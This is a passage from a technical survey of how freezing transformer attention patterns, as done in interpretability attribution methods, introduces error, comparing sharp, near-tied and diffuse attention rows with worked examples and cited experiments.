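Here A combines the query and key matrices, R is the maximum length of an input vector, and ‖·‖ is the most a matrix can stretch a vector. The limit grows like √n, so a text four times as long can make the head about twice as sensitive.

As the text gets longer, the frozen head can grow more sensitive at the same rate, so this result is not necessarily a warning against freezing long texts. In the proof, the standalone n comes from the value term, which freezing keeps, and the part with n + 1 comes from the key and query terms. If every position attends to the same token, a change in that token's value reaches all n outputs, and the combined effect grows like √n even with fixed weights. The worst-case inputs, for example, consist of one token and n − 1 copies of another, and when the input vectors have large enough norms, every copy attends almost entirely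 to the single token.

The difference between sensitivity and fixed-pattern error is even clearer when the input vectors grow longer while n stays the same. Each row then approaches one-hot attention, except when there are exact ties. The key and query terms vanish, leaving only the term that freezing keeps, but the head's sensitivity can still grow like √n. Castin and colleagues caution that this limit oversimplifies real attention, where rows tend to have more than one sizeable weight.

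They also measured whole attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. In BERT, with and without a mask hiding later tokens, and in an untrained GPT-2, sensitivity grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so it doubled when the text became 16 times as long. Inputs built to be difficult raised the growth to √n. In trained GPT-2, sensitivity sometimes grew faster than √n. They attribute this to its learned position encoding, which makes the length of the input vectors depend on the length of the text. All these figures are for the full derivative, with the three terms together. Finding the fixed-pattern error would require the same measurement on the difference between the full derivative and the frozen one.

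### When the error vanishes

The pair formula shows four ways for the error to be zero.

The first is for one position to have all the weight, which makes every product p_j p_l zero. Menary and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that, in the one-hot limit, small changes in the query and keys have no effect, and the head passes on any change in the selected message in full. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0 or 1 when several positions have finite scores, so for real rows the error is small rather than zero.

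Second, all the scores may change by the same amount. The factor exp(d_j) is then the same everywhere and cancels in the rescaling, so the weights stay the same however large the change is. A bias added to every key has this effect, since it adds the same number to every score in a row. A change in the query also has this effect if the attended keys all have the same dot product with that change.

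Multiplying all the scores by the same factor can change the output. In the three-position row, adding 0.2 to each score leaves the output unchanged, but raising each score by 10% lowers it by 0.41, because the highest score rises most. Scaling has no effect if the scores are already equal, which is one of the cases in Menary and colleagues' Theorem 8. They also note that evenly spread attention is stable to changes in the query if all the keys are identical. But attention is also evenly spread when the keys differ only in directions perpendicular to the query, and a change in the query can then make their scores unequal.

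In the third case, the values at all the attended positions are equal, so moving weight between them doesn't change the output. Castin and colleagues give the extreme example of a text made of identical input vectors, where attention is even but the key and query terms are both zero. A more realistic example is a first-layer head that splits its attention between two copies of the same word. In a model that encodes position only by rotating queries and keys, the two copies have the same value, so the split doesn't affect the output. If the perturbation changes one of the two values, freezing the pattern causes only a second-order error.

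Finally, the score changes may be uncorrelated with the values. Large changes in the weights can then have effects on the output that cancel out. Menary and colleagues suggest this could happen in a head with evenly spread attention if the keys and the messages carry independent kinds of information, for instance if the head chooses tokens by their position and copies their meaning.

This last case guarantees only that the first-order error is zero. For example, three positions with equal weights and values of 10, 10 and 40 give an output of 20. If their scores change by 0.1, −0.1 and 0, the covariance of score changes and values is zero, and the exact error is −0.03. If the score changes are ten times as large, the covariance is still zero but the error is −2.66.

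A sharp attention pattern is therefore enough to keep the error small, as long as the perturbation does not make the head switch to another token. Sharpness is not required, since a row split evenly between two copies of a word can be as safe to freeze as a row with 0.98 of its weight on one token.

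## When is a near-one-hot head safe to freeze, and when does it switch?

A previous-token head works much like a lookup, because nearly everything it outputs comes from one known position. Freezing it means treating it as a fixed connection between two positions. Menary and colleagues showed in their Theorem 5 that this treatment is exact for very small perturbations in the one-hot limit.

Real near-one-hot rows come close to this limit. In the two-position row with weights of 0.98 and 0.02 and values of 10 and 20, raising the first value by 4 and the first score by 0.5 raises the output by 3.87. The frozen head predicts a rise of 3.92, which is about 1% too high. In the three-position example, the same two changes at position 2 raised the output by 2.18, but the frozen head predicted only 0.98.

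### How much weight can a small perturbation move?

Theorem 5 covers only very small perturbations, but a simple bound covers larger ones. It uses the log-odds of the top weight p, which depend on the top score and on all the other scores together:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s_top − ln Σ_others exp(s_j)

*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to define successful retrieval. A head retrieves a token if the token's weight reaches a chosen threshold, which happens exactly when the right-hand side reaches the log-odds of that threshold.

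Now suppose that a perturbation changes no score by more than e. The first term on the right can fall by at most e, and the second can rise by at most e, so the log-odds fall by at most 2e. The function sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns log-odds back into a weight, which gives

new top weight ≥ sigmoid(ln(p / (1 − p)) − 2e)

If the top position's weight p is 0.95, its log-odds are 2.94. With e = 0.5, the log-odds cannot fall below 1.94, which corresponds to a weight of 0.875, so the top position loses at most 0.075. The same argument applies to any group of positions that gains weight, so at most 0.075 can move in the whole row. For an arbitrary row, the most that can move is tanh(e/2), or 0.245. A two-position row reaches this limit when its weights change from 0.62 and 0.38 to 0.38 and 0.62.

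The table shows the most weight that can move for several values of p and e.

| Largest score change, e | p = 0.95 | p = 0.98 | p = 0.999 | Any row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 0.230 | 0.111 | 0.006 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.507 | 0.051 | 0.762 |

The fixed-pattern error is at most the weight moved times the largest distance between two values in the row. If the values are no more than 10 apart, the row with p = 0.95 and e = 0.5 has an error of at most 0.75. This bound holds for any number of positions and any direction of the perturbation. But the protection shrinks quickly as e grows, and at e = 2 a row with 0.95 on one position is hardly safer than any other row.

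The guarantee is stated in terms of score changes, so an analyst still has to find out how far an edit to the residual stream moves the scores. Sharp heads can be more sensitive to such edits. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that the spread of a row's scores cannot exceed a limit set by the size of the query and key matrices and the length of the input vectors. Since layer normalisation restricts the length of the inputs, a head needs large matrices to be sharp, and these can also make a given edit change the scores more.

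### When the top position changes

The guarantee is of little use for large perturbations, where a sharp row can move more weight than an evenly split one. In the two-position example, the score gap fell by at most 1. If it falls by 5, the row that started at 0.98 and 0.02 moves 0.73 of its weight to the other position, while the evenly split row moves only 0.49. Both rows move 0.48 when the gap falls by 3.89, which is the sharp row's original gap. For larger drops, the sharp row moves more because it started with more weight on the position that loses it.

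Freezing a head may therefore give accurate predictions for small edits but fail completely when an analyst swaps one prompt for another. In the Claude Haiku 3.5 head described earlier, changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" cut the weight on one token from 0.87 to 0.08, a fall of 4.3 in log-odds. The slope at the original prompt is a poor predictor of such a change, which is also why gradient methods can miss saturated attention.

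Switching happens when a near-one-hot head moves its weight to a different position after a perturbation. Menary and colleagues call this circuit collapse. It occurs if, for some rival position j,

s_top − s_j < d_j − d_top

where d is again the change in a score. In words, the rival must gain more on the top position than it was behind. The score margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the next highest, is therefore the smallest relative change that can make a head switch.

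Theorem 7 of Menary and colleagues applies this condition to perturbations that change only the lengths of the query and keys. Suppose the query grows by a small fraction κ_q and the key at position j by a small fraction κ_j. If the scores are positive, the head switches when some rival satisfies

s_top / s_j < (1 + κ_q + κ_j) / (1 + κ_q + κ_top)

The inequality reverses for a rival with a negative score. If only the query's length changes, the right-hand side is 1 and the head cannot switch, because every score changes by the same factor, which preserves their order. The theorem does not cover changes in the query's direction, which can raise one score and lower another.

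Lowering the softmax temperature does not help either, because it also multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged. A row with scores of 10 and 6 has a top weight of 0.98. It switches if the top key shrinks by more than 25% and the rival key grows by as much. Doubling both scores raises the top weight to 0.9997, but the row still switches at the same 25% change.

A row with scores of 40 and 36 has exactly the same weights as the row with 10 and 6, because softmax depends only on the gap between scores. But the row with 40 and 36 switches when the two key lengths change by just over 5%. Two heads with identical attention patterns can therefore differ fivefold in how much noise in key length they tolerate, and the pattern alone does not show which head tolerates more.

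The angle between keys matters for the same reason. If all keys start at the same length and the top key points along the query, a rival key at a small angle θ (in radians) takes over when its length grows by a fraction of about θ²/2 relative to the top key's. That fraction is 1.5% for an angle of 10 degrees and about 14% for 30 degrees.

### Measured switching rates

Menary and colleagues studied changes in the length of a head's query and keys because layer normalisation can cause them. It rescales the whole residual-stream vector at once, so information that the head does not use can still affect these lengths.

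To see how much of this a trained model tolerates, they added random noise to these lengths in small models they had trained on integer addition and subtraction. They added noise to each layer separately so that errors did not build up across layers. They counted a row as sparse if its top weight was at least 0.95, and as switched if the noise moved its largest weight to a different position.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Noise at which 1% of sparse rows switched |
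|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 12 | 11% |
| Alternate | 8 | 12 | 7.5% |
| Large, with longer sums | 12 | 16 | 5.5% |

In the baseline model, the noise had to reach 17% before 1% of the rows moved at least 0.95 of their weight to a new position. Many of the rows that switched at lower noise were therefore no longer near-one-hot afterward.

A rate of 1% is low for a single row, but the baseline model computes 120 rows for every token, so about one would switch per token if all of them were near-one-hot. Noise of 11% could also be realistic, since 90% of the vectors that heads attended to in the baseline model had lengths within 20% of the median for their head. But a trained model should have learned to cope with most of this variation on familiar inputs, and the researchers simulated the interference instead of observing it.

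These rates do not carry over directly to large language models or to other perturbations. Random noise in a key's length differs from a deliberate edit to its direction. The large model's lower threshold may be due to its harder task as much as its size.

One remedy is to normalise the queries, keys and values themselves, which removes noise in their lengths. But models that Menary and colleagues trained this way had far fewer near-one-hot rows and did worse on sums longer than those in training.

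### A falling top score and a rising rival

The top weight and the score margin measure robustness to different things. Suppose a row has 0.95 of its weight on one position. If a single other position has the remaining 0.05, the margin is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. If 999 positions share the 0.05 equally, each has about 0.00005, and the margin is 9.85. The table shows how three perturbations change the top weight.

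| Perturbation | New top weight, one rival | New top weight, 999 rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Top score falls by 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| One rival's score rises by 3 | 0.49 | 0.949 |
| One rival's score rises by 9.85 | 0.001 | 0.49 |

When the top score falls by a given amount, the weight it loses depends only on the top weight, so the first perturbation lowers the top weight equally in both rows. But only the row with one rival switches. In the other row, each rival still has only 0.0005 of the weight, and over half of the output now comes from an average of 999 values. Freezing this row would cause a large error if that average differed from the top value, even though the head never switched.

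A single rival's score has to rise by the full margin before it can overtake the top score. In the row with 999 rivals, raising one rival's score by 3 barely matters. The margin does not protect against many rivals rising together, because raising all 999 scores by 3 has the same effect as lowering the top score by 3.

Proposition 8 of *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that, with the other scores fixed, the score of a position with a small weight α must rise by about L = ln(1/α) for the weight to become large. A rise of at most L − t leaves the weight at no more than about sigmoid(−t), while a rise of at least L + t takes it to sigmoid(t) or higher. For a weight of 0.001, L is 6.9. With t = 2, a rise of 4.9 leaves the weight at about 0.12, and a rise of 8.9 takes it to 0.88.

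The proposition also shows that the type of intervention matters. An analyst can replace the whole residual-stream vector at a position with the vector from another prompt, or replace only its component along one chosen direction. Let Δ be the difference between the two vectors and a the gradient of the position's score. To first order, replacing the whole vector changes the score by a · Δ. The best single direction changes it by

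½ (a · Δ + ‖a‖ ‖Δ‖)

This can be large even if a · Δ is zero, meaning the head does not respond at all to the difference between the two prompts. In that case, ‖a‖ ‖Δ‖ must be about 17.8, twice the required score change, to raise a weight from 0.001 to 0.88.

A row may therefore be safe to freeze when an analyst copies a whole vector from another prompt, but unsafe when a training procedure has searched for the most effective direction. The formula works well for the first layer that reads the edited vector. Its median correlation with the measured changes there was between 0.93 and 0.99 in the six small models Tanyel and Ayvaz tested. It is less informative about later layers, and attention to the edited position rose most in one of those layers in 34% to 64% of cases, depending on the model.

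### Why sharp heads lose their sharpness in long texts

Fixed-pattern analysis records new weights for each text, so a long text does not by itself cause an error. But length affects whether a row is near-one-hot in the first place, because every extra position adds to the softmax sum. Bansal and colleagues show that, to guarantee a weight of 1 − ε on one of T positions, a head needs a margin of

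ln((T − 1)(1 − ε) / ε)

If all the other positions have equal scores, the margin of 9.85 gives a weight of 0.95 with 1,000 positions, 0.65 with 10,000 and 0.16 with 100,000. To keep the weight at 0.95, the margin would have to grow by 2.3 each time the text became ten times as long. The other scores need not be equal, and *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) points out that a head that suppresses particular positions can reach the same top weight with a smaller margin.

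Veličković and colleagues prove that in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, the scores stay within fixed limits however long the text is, so the margin cannot keep growing. If δ is the spread between the highest and lowest score, no weight in a row of n positions can exceed exp(δ)/n. In any head that attends to the whole text, every weight therefore approaches zero as the text grows.

How soon this matters depends on the spread. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average spread across heads was 5.69 in the language model Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. At a spread of 5.69, one position can hold 0.95 of a row's weight only if the row has at most 16 positions, and in a row of 4,000 the top weight cannot exceed about 7%. The largest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, which would allow a weight of 0.95 in rows of up to about 138,000 positions. So the theorem rules out heads that stay sharp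 at every length, but some heads have enough spread to stay sharp at the lengths people use.

Some architectures restrict the scores further with QK norm, which normalises queries and keys before the head compares them. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), models with QK norm had lower-entropy attention than models without it, but put less weight on the passage they had to retrieve.

A long list of competing items can cause two different failures. Veličković and colleagues trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, but only 22.6% on sets of 4,096. They then sharpened the attention with a temperature that depended on each row's entropy, but accuracy on the sets of 4,096 rose only to 24.9%.

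Sharpening helps only if the right item already has the highest score, as Mohsenvand (2026) shows in *Attention at Absolute Zero* with two networks on the same task. One network, which compared items directly, fell to 42% accuracy on sets of 4,096. It was right at least 99.96% of the time when the same weights were run at zero temperature, where only the best scores count. It had ranked the items correctly but spread its attention too widely. The other network, which resembled the one Veličković and colleagues had trained, was right on only 36.3% of the sets at zero temperature. Small errors in its scores did not matter among 16 items but gave the wrong item the highest score among thousands.

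The first way freezing can fail is that the head attends less sharply without switching to another position. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) finds this in heads that attend to a fixed distance back. As the text gets longer, the peak stays at the right distance but becomes lower. A pattern frozen from a short text would still put the most weight on the right position in a longer text, but would overstate how much of the output comes from it.

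A few tokens with high attention scores can take more attention from the target than thousands with low scores. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) compared the scores that heads retrieving information from long contexts gave to passages closely resembling the target and to unrelated passages. Each token in a similar passage added about 340 times as much to the softmax sum as a token in an unrelated one. If only a tenth of the distracting tokens come from similar passages, that tenth contributes about 97% of what the distracting tokens add to the sum.

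Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found the same when testing whether five small language models could recall a secret code from earlier in the text. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of questions correctly even at 32,000 tokens. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy across the five models was at least 97% when no other statement gave a different code for the same item, but only 25% to 52% when at least one did.

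Liu also measured the eight heads in each model that attended most to the correct statement in a short text. When the filler was made of similar statements, their average weight on the correct statement fell from 0.51–0.77 to 0.17–0.31. Liu did not intervene on the attention weights, so the experiment does not prove that this drop caused the wrong answers. But it suggests that adding one contradictory sentence to a prompt tests a frozen retrieval head more severely than adding many pages of unrelated text.

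## Do broad averaging heads shift sharply under small perturbations?

Diffuse heads are not necessarily fragile under small perturbations. A near-one-hot row resists them because its top score is well ahead of the others. Without such a lead, even a slight change can reorder the positions in a diffuse row. In the earlier two-position example, the even row moved about 13 times as much weight as the sharp one. But an even split between two positions is a near-tie, and a head that averages over a hundred tokens can behave quite differently.

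### The case that diffuse heads are fragile

Theorem 6 of Menary and colleagues applies their first-order formulas to rows with equal weights. Small changes in the query or keys generally affect these rows, unlike rows in the one-hot limit. Freezing a uniform row can therefore leave out a first-order effect. If the row is uniform because its keys are identical, changing the query has no effect on the weights, but changing the keys can. If the query is zero instead, the weights can respond to changes in the query but not in the keys.

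Kim and colleagues give a more extreme example in their proof that attention's sensitivity has no global limit. They consider a head whose inputs are single numbers and set the input at one position, x_i, to zero. The query at that position is then zero, so all its scores are zero and its attention is uniform, whatever the other inputs are. The output at that position responds to x_i at a rate of

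a · Var(x) + 1/N

Here a is the product of the query and key weights, Var(x) is the variance of the N inputs, and each value equals its input. Freezing the pattern keeps only the 1/N term. The other inputs can be arbitrarily far apart, so the variance, and therefore the error, has no upper bound.

For example, let the inputs be 0, 10 and −10, and let a be 1. Raising the first input from 0 to 0.1 changes its scores from all zero to 0.01, 1 and −1, and its weights from one third each to 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09. The output rises from 0 to 5.76, but with frozen weights it would rise by only 0.03. The proof extends to vector inputs, and adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not avoid the problem.

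The sensitivity in this example comes from the distance between the inputs. The variance of the three inputs is 66.7 under uniform attention. If the head instead split its attention evenly between 10 and −10, the variance would be 100, the maximum for inputs in this range. A nearly even split between two distant inputs is therefore even more sensitive than uniform attention over all three.

### What input normalisation changes

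In a trained transformer, layer normalisation rescales each vector before it enters a head, so the head's inputs cannot be arbitrarily far apart. RMSNorm, a simpler version common in recent models, divides each vector by its length and then multiplies it by fixed, learned factors. Castin and colleagues point out that both kinds of normalisation keep every input within a distance R of zero, where R depends only on the model's parameters. The variance of the inputs therefore cannot exceed R², so the sensitivity is finite.

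The limit can still be high. In two BERT layers that Castin and colleagues studied, the input vectors had mean lengths of about 15.5 and 21.5, and vectors of those lengths could have a variance of up to about 240 and 460, respectively. The effect on the scores also depends on the query and key matrices. For real text in trained BERT and GPT-2, the researchers estimated that a combined measure of input length and matrix size was between 100 and 1,000. In their worst-case inputs, two scores differ by twice this measure.

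Normalisation thus makes the sensitivity finite, but it may still be very large. Kim and colleagues had warned that bounded inputs guarantee only that some limit on sensitivity exists, and that a very large limit is of little use. Normalisation also does not prevent uniform attention. RMSNorm does not shrink an input to zero, but the query matrix can still turn it into a query close to zero.

### How much softmax amplifies a change in scores

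These arguments mix the response of the attention weights with the distance between the inputs. The softmax Jacobian isolates the response. Its entries are p_j(1 − p_j) on the diagonal and −p_j p_l elsewhere, so it depends only on the attention weights. Its largest singular value, σ, is the largest factor by which it can scale the Euclidean length of a small vector of score changes.

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove tight limits on σ. If p_1 and p_2 are the two largest weights in the row, their Theorem 2 gives

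p_2 ≤ σ ≤ p_1(1 − p_1 + p_2)

The theorem places similar limits on all the other singular values. The upper limit is small for a uniform row over many tokens because p_1 is small, and it is small for a near-one-hot row because the factor in brackets is small. The upper limit reaches its maximum of 1/2 only when two positions each have half the weight.

| Attention row | Largest singular value, σ |
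|---|---|
| 0.98 on one token, 0.02 on another | 0.039 |
| 0.98 on one token, 0.02 shared by 100 others | 0.020 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 on one token, 0.5 shared by 1,000 others | 0.25 |
| Three equal weights | 0.33 |
| 100 equal weights | 0.01 |

The upper limit is exact for these rows. By this measure, the uniform row over 100 tokens is the most stable, and the near-ties are fragile. If the limit is below 0.1, the top weight must be either below 0.113 or above 0.887. A uniform row over N tokens has a σ of 1/N, so it is less stable over fewer tokens, and with only two or three it is a near-tie.

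*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) shows that the maximum of 1/2 holds for a family of ways to measure the changes. One of them compares the largest change in any weight with the largest change in any score. By that measure, a row's sensitivity is the largest value of 2p_j(1 − p_j), where p_j is the weight on position j. This equals 1/2 whenever one position has half the weight, even if a thousand others share the rest. Castin and colleagues' worst case, which consists of one vector and many copies of another, has this pattern in extremely long texts, where each copy puts about half its attention on the lone vector.

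Trained models contain rows this sensitive. Nair ran GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts from each of two datasets, added small random changes to the attention scores, and recorded the largest response in any row. It was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B on one dataset. These are maxima, so they don't show how common such rows are. The second token of any text has only two positions to attend to, so some near-ties may come from very short rows.

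Yudin and colleagues measured typical rows in ViT-L, a vision transformer that treats an image as a sequence of patches. They compared three estimates of σ with its true value and averaged the errors over heads, layers and images:

| Estimate | Mean relative error |
|---|---|
| p_1(1 − p_1 + p_2) | 3.5% |
| 2p_1(1 − p_1) | 85% |
| p_1 | about 2,000% |

The second estimate does not use the second-largest weight. It is exact when two positions hold all the weight, and nearly twice the true value when many positions share the weight not held by the top one. An average error of 85% therefore suggests that two-way ties were uncommon in this model. The third estimate is so poor because it gives a high sensitivity for one-hot rows. The smallest values of σ came from rows close to one-hot or uniform, as the theorem predicts.

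### From the weights to the output

A small softmax Jacobian limits how far the attention weights move, but the output also depends on the inputs. Theorem 3 of Yudin and colleagues combines the two. It states that the sensitivity of a whole head is at most

‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ max_i σ_i)

where P is the attention pattern, X is the matrix of all the inputs, A combines the query and key matrices, and σ_i is the largest singular value of the softmax Jacobian for row i. The norm ‖·‖ is again the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The part with ‖P‖ comes from the values, and a frozen head keeps it. The other part comes from the queries and keys, half from each, so it limits the first-order fixed-pattern error. It depends on the most sensitive row, which means that a single near-tie can raise the limit for the whole head.

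This limit does not guarantee that diffuse heads are stable. If N inputs of norm R all point in a similar direction, ‖X‖² is about N R². For uniform attention σ_i is 1/N, so their product is about R², whatever the value of N. A longer text makes softmax less sensitive to a change of a given size, but it also adds inputs whose scores can change together.

Yudin and colleagues acknowledge that their limit can in principle grow faster with the length of the text than the √n limit of Castin and colleagues. But on 5,000 images, each split into 196 patches, it came closer to the true sensitivity of ViT-L than the earlier limits did.

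Yudin and colleagues also used their result to make a model more stable. While training a smaller vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, they penalised rows with a large p_1(1 − p_1 + p_2). This pushes attention towards either extreme and away from near-ties. Accuracy on images with deliberately misleading pixel changes rose from 13% to 19% under one of the attacks they tried, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91% to 89%. The whole model's sensitivity also fell considerably. That sensitivity includes effects that would remain if a head's attention pattern were frozen, so the experiment supports the theory only indirectly on the question of freezing.

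### A uniform row over 100 tokens

Suppose an attention row gives each of 100 tokens a weight of 0.01. If the score of one token rises by 1, its weight rises to 0.027, so less than 0.02 of the attention moves. If the scores of 50 tokens rise by 1, their combined weight rises from 0.50 to 0.73, so 0.23 of the attention moves. The same amount moves when two tokens each have a weight of 0.50 and the score of one rises by 1.

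Both results are consistent with a σ of only 0.01. When half the scores rise, each weight changes by less than 0.005, but the 100 changes add up. The perturbation is also much larger when measured by the length of the whole vector of score changes. A diffuse row with a small σ therefore changes little when a few scores change, but it can still shift substantially when many scores change moderately.

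*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves in Lemma 5 that when a transformer reads n symbols, replacing one of them changes the final activation at the last position by at most a constant divided by n. The constant depends on the model's parameters and may be large. The paper applies the lemma to parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Flipping any bit reverses the correct answer, but in a long string it barely changes the activation that the model must use to give that answer.

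The lemma excludes changes to the last symbol, which would alter the query there and therefore every score at once. Tokens with similar keys get similar changes in score, so a new query can easily move attention from one group of tokens to another. For instance, in a text that is half English and half French, a small shift in the query toward the keys of the French tokens could raise thousands of scores together.

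Changes in the keys can line up in the same way. Switching off an earlier head may alter the keys of all the tokens it had marked as names or as part of a quotation. As before, these changes affect the attention pattern only if they differ between groups of tokens.

### When the tokens have the same value

By the covariance formula, moving attention changes the output only if the tokens that gain weight have different values from those that lose it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) describes a case, called attention self-repair, where the weight moves between tokens with the same value. Take three positions with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing the first score moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second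 score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves all the attention to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

Their Proposition 3.1 covers rows where the match is only approximate. Let g_j be the change in a logit per unit of weight on position j. The slope of the logit with respect to position j's score is

p_j Σ_k p_k (g_j − g_k)

Choose a small threshold ε, and suppose that g is the same for all positions whose weight is above it. For each of those positions, the slope is then at most

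ε p_j Σ_k |g_j − g_k|

where the sum runs only over the positions at or below the threshold. The heavily weighted positions cancel one another, and only the small weights contribute.

For example, suppose two tokens each have weight 0.495 and value 10, and ten others each have weight 0.001 and value 0. The output is 9.9, and σ is 0.495, close to the maximum, but the slope of the output with respect to either of the two large scores is only about 0.05. If one of those scores falls by 5, the output drops only to 9.8. If both fall by 5, it drops to 4.0. Assuming the values stay the same, freezing the attention pattern would keep the output at 9.9, giving an error of 0.1 in the first case and 5.9 in the second.

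When tokens are perturbed one at a time, this row appears safe to freeze, and it is safe as long as later perturbations also affect only one of the two tokens. Edin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about measuring importance. If a change earlier in the model would alter several scores together, one should measure their joint effect, but it is hard to know in advance which scores will change because the number of possible paths to a later layer grows exponentially with depth.

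To see how often self-repair occurs in language models, the researchers examined the most important 1% of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two positions in the row had more than 0.01 of the weight and the values of g at all such positions were within roughly 10% of one another. Every input had such cases, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, so these counts are only a rough guide. In the cases found in Llama-3.2 1B, removing the two highest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The researchers designed an attribution method, GIM, to correct for this.

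The same cancellation can happen in a diffuse row whose tokens all have nearly the same value.

### Noise that averages out

Errors can also cancel when the values differ, provided that the score changes are unrelated to them. Theorem 8 of Menary and colleagues shows this for a uniform row whose keys change slightly in length. All the scores in such a row are equal, say to s. If the key at position j grows by a small fraction κ_j, the output changes by about

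s × average of κ_j (m_j − m̄)

where m̄ is the average message and m_j is the message from position j (its value multiplied by the output matrix). If the length changes are independent of the messages, the positive and negative terms tend to cancel. The cancellation improves with the number of tokens, and for independent noise the typical error falls like 1/√N.

Menary and colleagues also tested how noise in the lengths of queries and keys affects their model's accuracy at addition. They added noise either to rows with a top weight of at least 0.95 or to rows with a top weight below 0.70. Noise of a few percent did little harm in the rows at or above 0.95, and most of the loss in accuracy came from noise in the rows below 0.70.

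This does not confirm that diffuse heads are fragile, because a top weight below 0.70 is also typical of near-ties, and Theorem 8 suggests that independent noise in the keys should do more damage to near-ties. The researchers offer other explanations: rows in the second group may be more common or matter more to the model, and noise in early layers also disturbs the inputs of later ones.

The table compares a uniform row over 100 tokens with a two-way tie. In both rows, half the tokens have a fixed value of 10 and half have a fixed value of 20. For random changes, the table gives the root-mean-square error.

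| Change in scores | Error, 100 equal weights | Error, two equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| All scores rise by 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One token with a value of 20 rises by 1 | 0.08 | 2.31 |
| Each score rises or falls by 0.5 at random | 0.23 | 1.63 |
| All tokens with a value of 20 rise by 1 | 2.31 | 2.31 |

The random changes are those Theorem 8 would describe if every score were 5 and the key lengths varied by 10% in either direction. In the uniform row, they cause a tenth as much error as changes that line up with the values. With 10,000 tokens, they would cause a hundredth as much, while the error from aligned changes would still be 2.31. In the two-way tie, there are too few terms to cancel reliably, so the random error stays large.

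A diffuse head can therefore be almost unaffected by a perturbation or as sensitive as a near-tie, depending on whether the score changes correlate with differences in value. Near-ties are the most sensitive per unit of score change, because changing just one score can move a large share of the attention.

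## What do experiments on trained models show?

In theory, a small perturbation should change a near-one-hot row little and a near-tie much more, while its effect on a diffuse row depends on which scores change together. One could test this on a language model by perturbing it with its attention patterns free, repeating the run with them frozen, and comparing the errors in sharp and broad rows. A limited literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that sorts fixed-pattern error by entropy or maximum weight. The closest experiment it found is Menary and colleagues' noise test on small arithmetic models, mentioned in the previous section. Other researchers have frozen attention in language models and measured the effect, but they froze sharp and broad heads together.

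### Noise in sharp and broad rows

Menary and colleagues trained the main model in this experiment on sums such as 453+16+17−846, which it reads one character at a time. Each sum has three, four or six numbers of two or three digits. On new sums of the same kind, the model predicted 91.4% of the answer's characters correctly.

The researchers then randomly changed the lengths of all queries, keys and messages in every layer at once. Noise of 1% lowered accuracy by about 10% or more, and by about 20% or more in an 8-layer version. Some of this loss came from the changes to the messages, which would still affect the output if the attention patterns were frozen.

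To compare rows by sharpness, the researchers added noise only to the queries and keys. This noise would have no effect if the attention patterns were frozen, so any loss of accuracy must come from changes in the attention weights. Noise of about 1% had little effect on accuracy in near-one-hot rows but lowered it in rows with a top weight below 0.70. The 8-layer model gave the same result.

This fits the limits derived earlier. Changing a key's length by 1% changes a score of 10 by 0.1. Score changes of up to 0.1 can move at most 0.010 of the attention weight in a row with 0.95 of its weight on one position, but up to 0.050 in rows with other distributions.

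However, the experiment does not prove that sharpness caused the difference. The rows below 0.70 may affect the model's output more, and they include near-ties as well as diffuse rows. Noise in early layers also changed the inputs to later layers, so a group with more of its rows in early layers would seem more fragile than it is. Some of the near-one-hot rows may be attention sinks, and removing heads that attend mostly to a sink often does little harm.

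Accuracy is also an indirect measure of the error from treating an attention pattern as fixed, because a model can give the same answer despite an error in one head. A cleaner test would perturb equal numbers of near-one-hot, nearly tied and diffuse rows, one layer at a time, and record how much each head's output changed.

### A mismatch that does not come from attention

The error that Ameisen and colleagues measured on their local replacement model has causes other than freezing, although it looks like a measure of the error freezing introduces. The local replacement model is the simplified copy of a network that underlies their attribution graphs, and they build it separately for each prompt. It replaces the MLP blocks with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate the blocks' outputs using a small number of active features. The researchers add back, as a constant, whatever the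 transcoders get wrong on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors, so the copy can differ from the original only when something is perturbed.

The researchers perturbed an 18-layer language model and its copy at a single token position and compared the changes in every later layer. In some runs they altered an earlier feature, and in others they added either a random direction or a direction that a feature responds to. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4.

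If the error is measured relative to the size of the true change, the lowest possible normalised error at a cosine similarity of 0.8 is 0.36 (1 − 0.8²). At this point, therefore, the changes differ mainly in direction and only a little in size. In later layers, the error in direction grew gradually, while the error in size became very large.

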